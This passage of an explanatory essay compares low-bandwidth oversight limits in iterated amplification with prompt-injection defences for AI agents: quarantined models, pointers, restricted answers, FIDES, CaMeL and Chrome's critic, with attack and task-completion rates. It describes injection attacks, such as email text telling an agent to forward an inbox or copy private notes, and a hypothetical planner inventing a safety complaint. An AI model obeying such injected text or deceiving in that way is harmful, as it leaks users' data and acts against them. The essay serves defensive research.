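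Written instructions can help by stating what the message must contain. *Subagents vs Agent Skills* (Piriyakulkij, Lawrence and colleagues, 2026) compared two ways of using the same instructions. In one, a single agent loaded the instructions and continued with the task. In the other, a subagent received the instructions and a request, worked separately and sent back only its answer.

The first set of instructions came from people, who had described useful knowledge but rarely specified what a subagent should receive or return. With these instructions, the single agent did at least as well as the subagents for every model tested. The second set gave a step-by-step procedure and specified its exact inputs and outputs. With these, the subagents did better, and smaller models gained the most.

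The second set of instructions is much like an overseer's manual, but Piriyakulkij and colleagues had to solve the tasks before they could write it. They ran agents on each task three times and wrote the instructions from the successful attempts. This worked for 64 of the 87 tasks, and they tested the instructions on those same 64. The comparison shows that good instructions can make up for a narrow view, but not that anyone could write them for a task that nobody has yet solved.

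A narrow view may also have advantages besides security. Language models tend to reason less well as their input gets longer. When Piriyakulkij and colleagues added descriptions of tools that the agents didn't need, performance fell more slowly with subagents than with a single agent. However, using subagents took more text in total, because the main agent had to repeat information that each subagent could not see.

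### How close were these tests to 10⁸ inputs?

Christiano's safer limit of 10⁸ inputs is 26.6 bits. The estimates below are based on 2.6 bits per English word, as before, with 500 words per page and six characters per word, including the space.

| Experiment | What one worker could see | Approximate size |
|---|---|---|
| Relay programming | Ten pages of notes, not counting the code | 13,000 bits |
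| Film reviews | 400 to 600 characters | 170 to 260 bits |
| Towers of Hanoi | Position of 20 disks and the previous move | 33 bits |
| Repeated shuffles | One question and two replies | 24 bits |

The film-review judges had a very narrow view by ordinary standards, but 260 bits allows about 10⁷⁸ different messages, far more than the 10³⁰ that Christiano considered unsafe.

Each of the 20 disks can be on any of three pegs, which gives 3²⁰ positions. At most three previous moves could have led to each position, so there are up to 3²¹ inputs, or about 10 billion. A run without mistakes uses only 1,048,575 of them, one for each move. Developers could check all of those in advance, though they would have to solve the puzzle to do it.

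The shuffling problem fits within the limit. There are 64 items and up to 64 shuffles, so an overseer could receive any of 4,096 questions. Each of the two replies has 64 possible values, so there are 4,096 × 64 × 64, or about 17 million, possible sequences.

Only a few pixels of a picture fit within the limit, because a judge needs to know where each pixel is as well as how dark it is. Saunders estimated that 10⁸ inputs would allow six pixels, but that estimate counted only their shades. In a picture of 28 by 28 pixels with 16 shades, there are about 79 million ways to choose two pixels and their shades, so a judge within the limit could see any two pixels but not any three.

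The AI subagents had no comparable limit, since they could read files, web pages and the output of other programs. In Saunders's terms, they were high-bandwidth overseers who knew only part of the task. Their success at research and financial analysis is evidence that open-ended work can be divided among workers who read freely, but it is little evidence about workers who can read only a few words.

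People already knew complete methods for the two tasks that came close to the limit, shuffling and Towers of Hanoi, and nobody attacked the workers in either one. The film-review experts argued for false claims, and debaters sometimes defended wrong answers, but they were trying to mislead a judge about a fact, not to make the judge stop cooperating with the user. No experiment has yet given overseers a fixed set of messages and an open-ended task, such as advising a clinic on its lease, while an attacker tried to corrupt them.

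## Do restricted channels protect AI agents in use today?

People already try to take control of AI agents that read email and web pages. In a prompt injection, text in a web page, message or file acts as an instruction to the model that reads it. The model may then send private data to a stranger or delete a file when its user asked for neither. OpenAI's *Designing agents to resist prompt injection* reports that outside security researchers found an attack on ChatGPT in 2025 that worked 50% of the time in testing.

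The defence closest to a low-bandwidth overseer splits the agent into two models. A quarantined model reads the untrusted text but cannot use tools such as programs that send email or make payments. A planner can use the tools, but the quarantined model can send it only a number, a yes or no, a choice from a fixed list, or a pointer. Simon Willison, a software developer, proposed an early version in 2023.

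### Booking the cheapest flight

*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) describes a system called FIDES that can work this way. The paper's example is an email asking for a meeting, but similar steps could book a flight. Suppose the clinic's manager tells an agent, "If the travel agency's email lists a flight to Oslo for under 300, book the cheapest one."

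1. The planner reads the manager's request and asks for the email. An ordinary program fetches it, labels it untrusted, and gives the planner only the pointer [email].
2. The planner asks the quarantined model whether [email] lists a flight to Oslo for under 300. The program forces the answer to be yes or no.
3. The planner opens the answer and sees "yes".
4. The planner asks the quarantined model for the details of the cheapest flight. The program stores them as [flight], which the planner doesn't open.
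5. The planner asks to book [flight]. The program checks that the rules allow this, then passes the details to the booking tool.

If the email also contains an instruction to forward the manager's inbox, the quarantined model may try to follow it. But that model can't send email, and the planner never receives the instruction.

Costa and colleagues rank types of answer by how much information they can carry. A yes or no carries one bit, a choice from eight options carries three bits, and free text has no limit. A developer can therefore let the agent book a flight after the planner reads a yes-or-no answer from an untrusted email, but not after it reads free text from one. The information adds up over repeated answers, as it does over an overseer's messages. A series of 27 yes-or-no answers has about 134 million possible sequences, more than Christiano's safer limit of 100 million.

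CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues introduced in 2025, gives the planner even less information. According to *CaMeLoT* (2026), the planner turns the user's request into a short computer program, which ordinary software then runs, calling the quarantined model where necessary. For the flight, the planner would have to write in advance what to do if the answer is yes or no.

### Attacks stopped and tasks lost

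*Preventing Prompt Injection with Type-Directed Privilege Separation* (Jacob, Alghamdi and colleagues, 2025) tested restricted answers on three agents. In the shopping agent, the quarantined model gave each customer review two scores from 0 to 10, and the planner saw only the median scores and the number of reviews. In the calendar agent, the quarantined model turned the other person's emails into a list of possible meeting times.

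The programming agent had to fix bugs described in written reports. The quarantined model read the report and returned one of 52 listed bug types, along with the files and line numbers to examine. Another model used these to write three repair plans. A judge that had read the report then chose the best plan, but could return only the plan's number.

| Agent | Tasks completed, unrestricted | Tasks completed, restricted | Attacks successful, unrestricted | Attacks successful, restricted |
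|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shopping | 21.8% | 22.4% | 31.7% | 0% |
| Calendar | 90.0% | 91.0% | 63.0% | 0% |
| Programming | 68.3% | 45.0% | 98.9% | 0% |

The restricted channel caused no measurable loss in performance for the shopping and calendar agents. The programming agent fixed 81 of 180 bugs with the restricted channel, compared with 123 without it. Jacob and colleagues attributed this drop to the importance of ordinary language in bug reports. A line number can't convey what a user expected the software to do. The restricted design also needed considerable testing on a separate set of bugs before it worked well.

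Jacob and colleagues used one fixed attack text for each agent, so other attacks might succeed more or less often against an unrestricted agent. The zero success rates depend less on the wording, because the attack text never reaches the planner.

Some newer models resist fixed attacks fairly well without any restriction. *AutoDojo* (2026) reports that such attacks succeeded less than 10% of the time against DeepSeek-v4-Pro. Adding PIGuard, a filter that looks for injections, stopped all of these attacks but reduced the share of tasks completed from 89.5% to 54.4%. Attacks that AutoDojo generated against the filtered model succeeded 8.2% of the time. A filter can therefore reduce task completion more than restricted answers do and still let attacks through, though the two defenses were tested on different tasks and models.

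Costa and colleagues tested pointers on AgentDojo, a collection of 97 simulated tasks and 36 goals for attackers. They also tested rules that block sensitive actions once the planner has read untrusted text. The table gives the percentage of tasks that GPT-4o agents completed without attacks, followed by the number of successful attacks in a separate test.

| | Planner reads everything | Planner reads everything, with rules | Planner can't open pointers | FIDES, with rules |
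|---|---|---|---|---|
| Office work | 75.0 | 37.0 | 47.5 | 59.0 |
| Travel | 70.0 | 73.0 | 43.0 | 41.0 |
| Banking | 98.8 | 37.5 | 57.4 | 52.5 |
| Workplace messaging | 93.3 | 20.0 | 38.1 | 47.6 |
| Successful attacks | 152 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The rules stopped every attack even when the planner read everything, but they also blocked much of the legitimate work. The planner that couldn't open pointers most resembled a low-bandwidth overseer, and it resisted every attack without any rules. FIDES completed more office and messaging tasks because its planner could ask a quarantined model about the text. Switching to a stronger model, OpenAI's reasoning model o1, raised the share of travel tasks FIDES completed from 41% to 68%.

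Costa and colleagues labelled a kind of data untrusted if any AgentDojo attack used it, so the labels covered every place where an attack could appear, an advantage a developer wouldn't have. They also left restricted answers such as yes or no out of the test, because most of the tasks didn't need them. Their results therefore support pointers and rules, while the evidence for restricted answers comes mainly from Jacob and colleagues.

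### Work that needs the text itself

An agent can't follow written instructions that its planner isn't allowed to read. Many AgentDojo banking tasks ask the agent to open a file and do what it says. Once FIDES had read the file, the rules blocked most banking actions, including scheduling payments and updating the user's details.

Restricted answers make some of these tasks possible if a developer foresees them. Costa and colleagues suggested letting the quarantined model choose from a list of actions, such as scheduling a meeting, sending an out-of-office reply or forwarding the email. If the email asks for a refund, none of these options fits, so the planner can't learn what the sender wants.

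Tasks that leave the action open are also the most exposed to attack. In *AutoDojo*'s banking tests with Gemini 2.5 Flash and no defence, attacks succeeded 66.7% of the time when the user left the choice of action open and 13.9% of the time when the user fully specified the task. Some useful work requires the agent to obey text from outside, so the restriction rules that work out.

In other tasks, a restricted channel removes information that the planner needs. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) examines ten kinds of agent but doesn't measure their performance. An agent that searches a database but can't read the results can't judge whether they answer the user's question. A programming agent that sees only a formal list of another program's functions doesn't see the descriptions and examples that show how to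 use them.

A restricted channel is also a serious burden when an agent must react to a changing screen. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) adapts CaMeL to agents that click and type. The planner can't see the screen, so it must write a branch for everything that might appear, such as a cookie notice or a login page. A quarantined model then answers yes-or-no questions about the screen, and ordinary software follows the matching branch.

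These plans averaged about 40 branches, compared with fewer than four for AgentDojo tasks, and roughly half of a plan's steps never ran. On OSWorld, a collection of realistic computer tasks, the restricted agents kept at most 57% of the performance of frontier models. Foerster and colleagues also had to add routines for common situations, such as handling cookie notices, to the planner's instructions. These routines are much like entries in an overseer's manual, and they required a lot of engineering even for familiar programs.

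### When a permitted answer is false

A restricted answer can still be wrong. If the travel agency's email lists a false price, the quarantined model may choose the wrong flight, and the planner will book it. A developer could reduce this risk by having the booking tool check the airline's price and reject any flight that costs 300 or more, but this works only for facts the tool can check.

Beurer-Kellner and colleagues showed how to limit the damage by having a separate copy of the quarantined model read each file. If an agent must find this month's invoices and send them to an accountant, each copy answers whether its file is an invoice. A malicious file can cause its own wrongful inclusion, but can't change the answer about any other file. The shopping agent's median scores give similar protection against one dishonest review, though not against someone who writes most of the reviews.

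False answers are harder to contain when they determine the agent's next action. In Foerster and colleagues' design, a misleading screen can produce a false "yes" and send the agent down a branch that the planner wrote for a different situation. The result could be harmful even though the planner approved every action in that branch. Foerster and colleagues tried checking the screen against the page's underlying code and asking a second model, but expected any such defence only to reduce the risk.

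A pointer also protects only a model that doesn't open it. If the planner sends [summary] to the manager, the manager reads whatever the quarantined model wrote. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (2026) describes an attack that makes the quarantined model copy private notes into a reply, which the planner then sends. Labelling the notes as private can stop this, but labels that follow only the text may miss information an agent reveals through its choice of action. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) notes that most such systems tolerate a leak of about one bit per run.

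### Products with restricted channels

In May 2026, Microsoft released FIDES as an experimental part of Agent Framework, its toolkit for building agents. By default, the framework replaces untrusted text with a pointer and uses a quarantined model to process the text. Microsoft's *Stop prompt injection from hijacking your agent* (2026) acknowledges that this requires a second model and leaves the main agent working from summaries.

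A summary can contain free text, so this channel is wider than a yes-or-no answer. The framework still labels the summary untrusted and can block sensitive actions that depend on it. But if a developer forgets to label a source of data, the framework treats that data as trusted. Microsoft's *Information-flow control* presents restricted answers as a direction for future work.

Google's Chrome browser limits the information available to the model that checks its AI agent's actions. A planner model reads the web page and proposes an action, and a separate model, the User Alignment Critic, approves or rejects it. According to Parker (2025), *Architecting Security for Agentic Capabilities in Chrome*, the critic receives only information about the action, not the unfiltered page. If the user asked for a T-shirt and the planner tries to open a bank account page, the critic can reject the action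 without reading whatever misled the planner. But the critic has less evidence to judge by when a harmful action looks like part of the task.

Neither Microsoft's nor Google's announcement gives attack success rates. OpenAI's *Safety in building agents* recommends that developers use fixed lists and formats to pass information between agents, but warns that this doesn't fully remove the risk.

### What carries over to iterated amplification

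These systems are good evidence for one part of Christiano's security argument, that limiting what a decision-maker reads can stop an attack that would otherwise succeed. The programming agent's losses also support Wei Dai's objection about translators who can't see the whole sentence.

However, the protection in Jacob and colleagues' system comes from the fact that a number or a choice from an approved list can't state a new instruction, not from having few enough possible messages to test. In a project of 1,000 files with 1,000 lines each, their programming agent could point to a single place in the code using about four billion combinations of file, line range and role. That is already 40 times Christiano's safer limit, and a message can list more than one place.

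The quarantined model also reads the untrusted text in full, as a high-bandwidth overseer would. Developers accept that an attack may corrupt it and make sure it can't act. In iterated amplification, overseers' answers can become training examples, so a corrupted answer could affect the next model even if the overseer who gave it had no tools.

The planner also has a wide view, because it reads the user's whole request. In meta-execution, even the first overseer sees the request only through a pointer. The AI agents' results therefore don't show how well a group could understand the manager if nobody read the manager's message.

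A group of agents also needs protection at every boundary, including those between agents. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) describes an attack that starts in a database and reaches an email agent through another agent's message. The email agent's planner treats the message as a trusted request and reads it directly. Saunders's limit covers every message, so a tree of a million overseers would have to enforce it at every connection.

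None of these defences would catch a mistake in how the planner divides the work. Costa and colleagues note that a model can misread what its user wants even when all the data is trustworthy. For example, if the manager asks for a cheap way out of the scanner lease and the planner decides to invent a safety complaint, the rules would allow every step because no outside text has influenced the planner.
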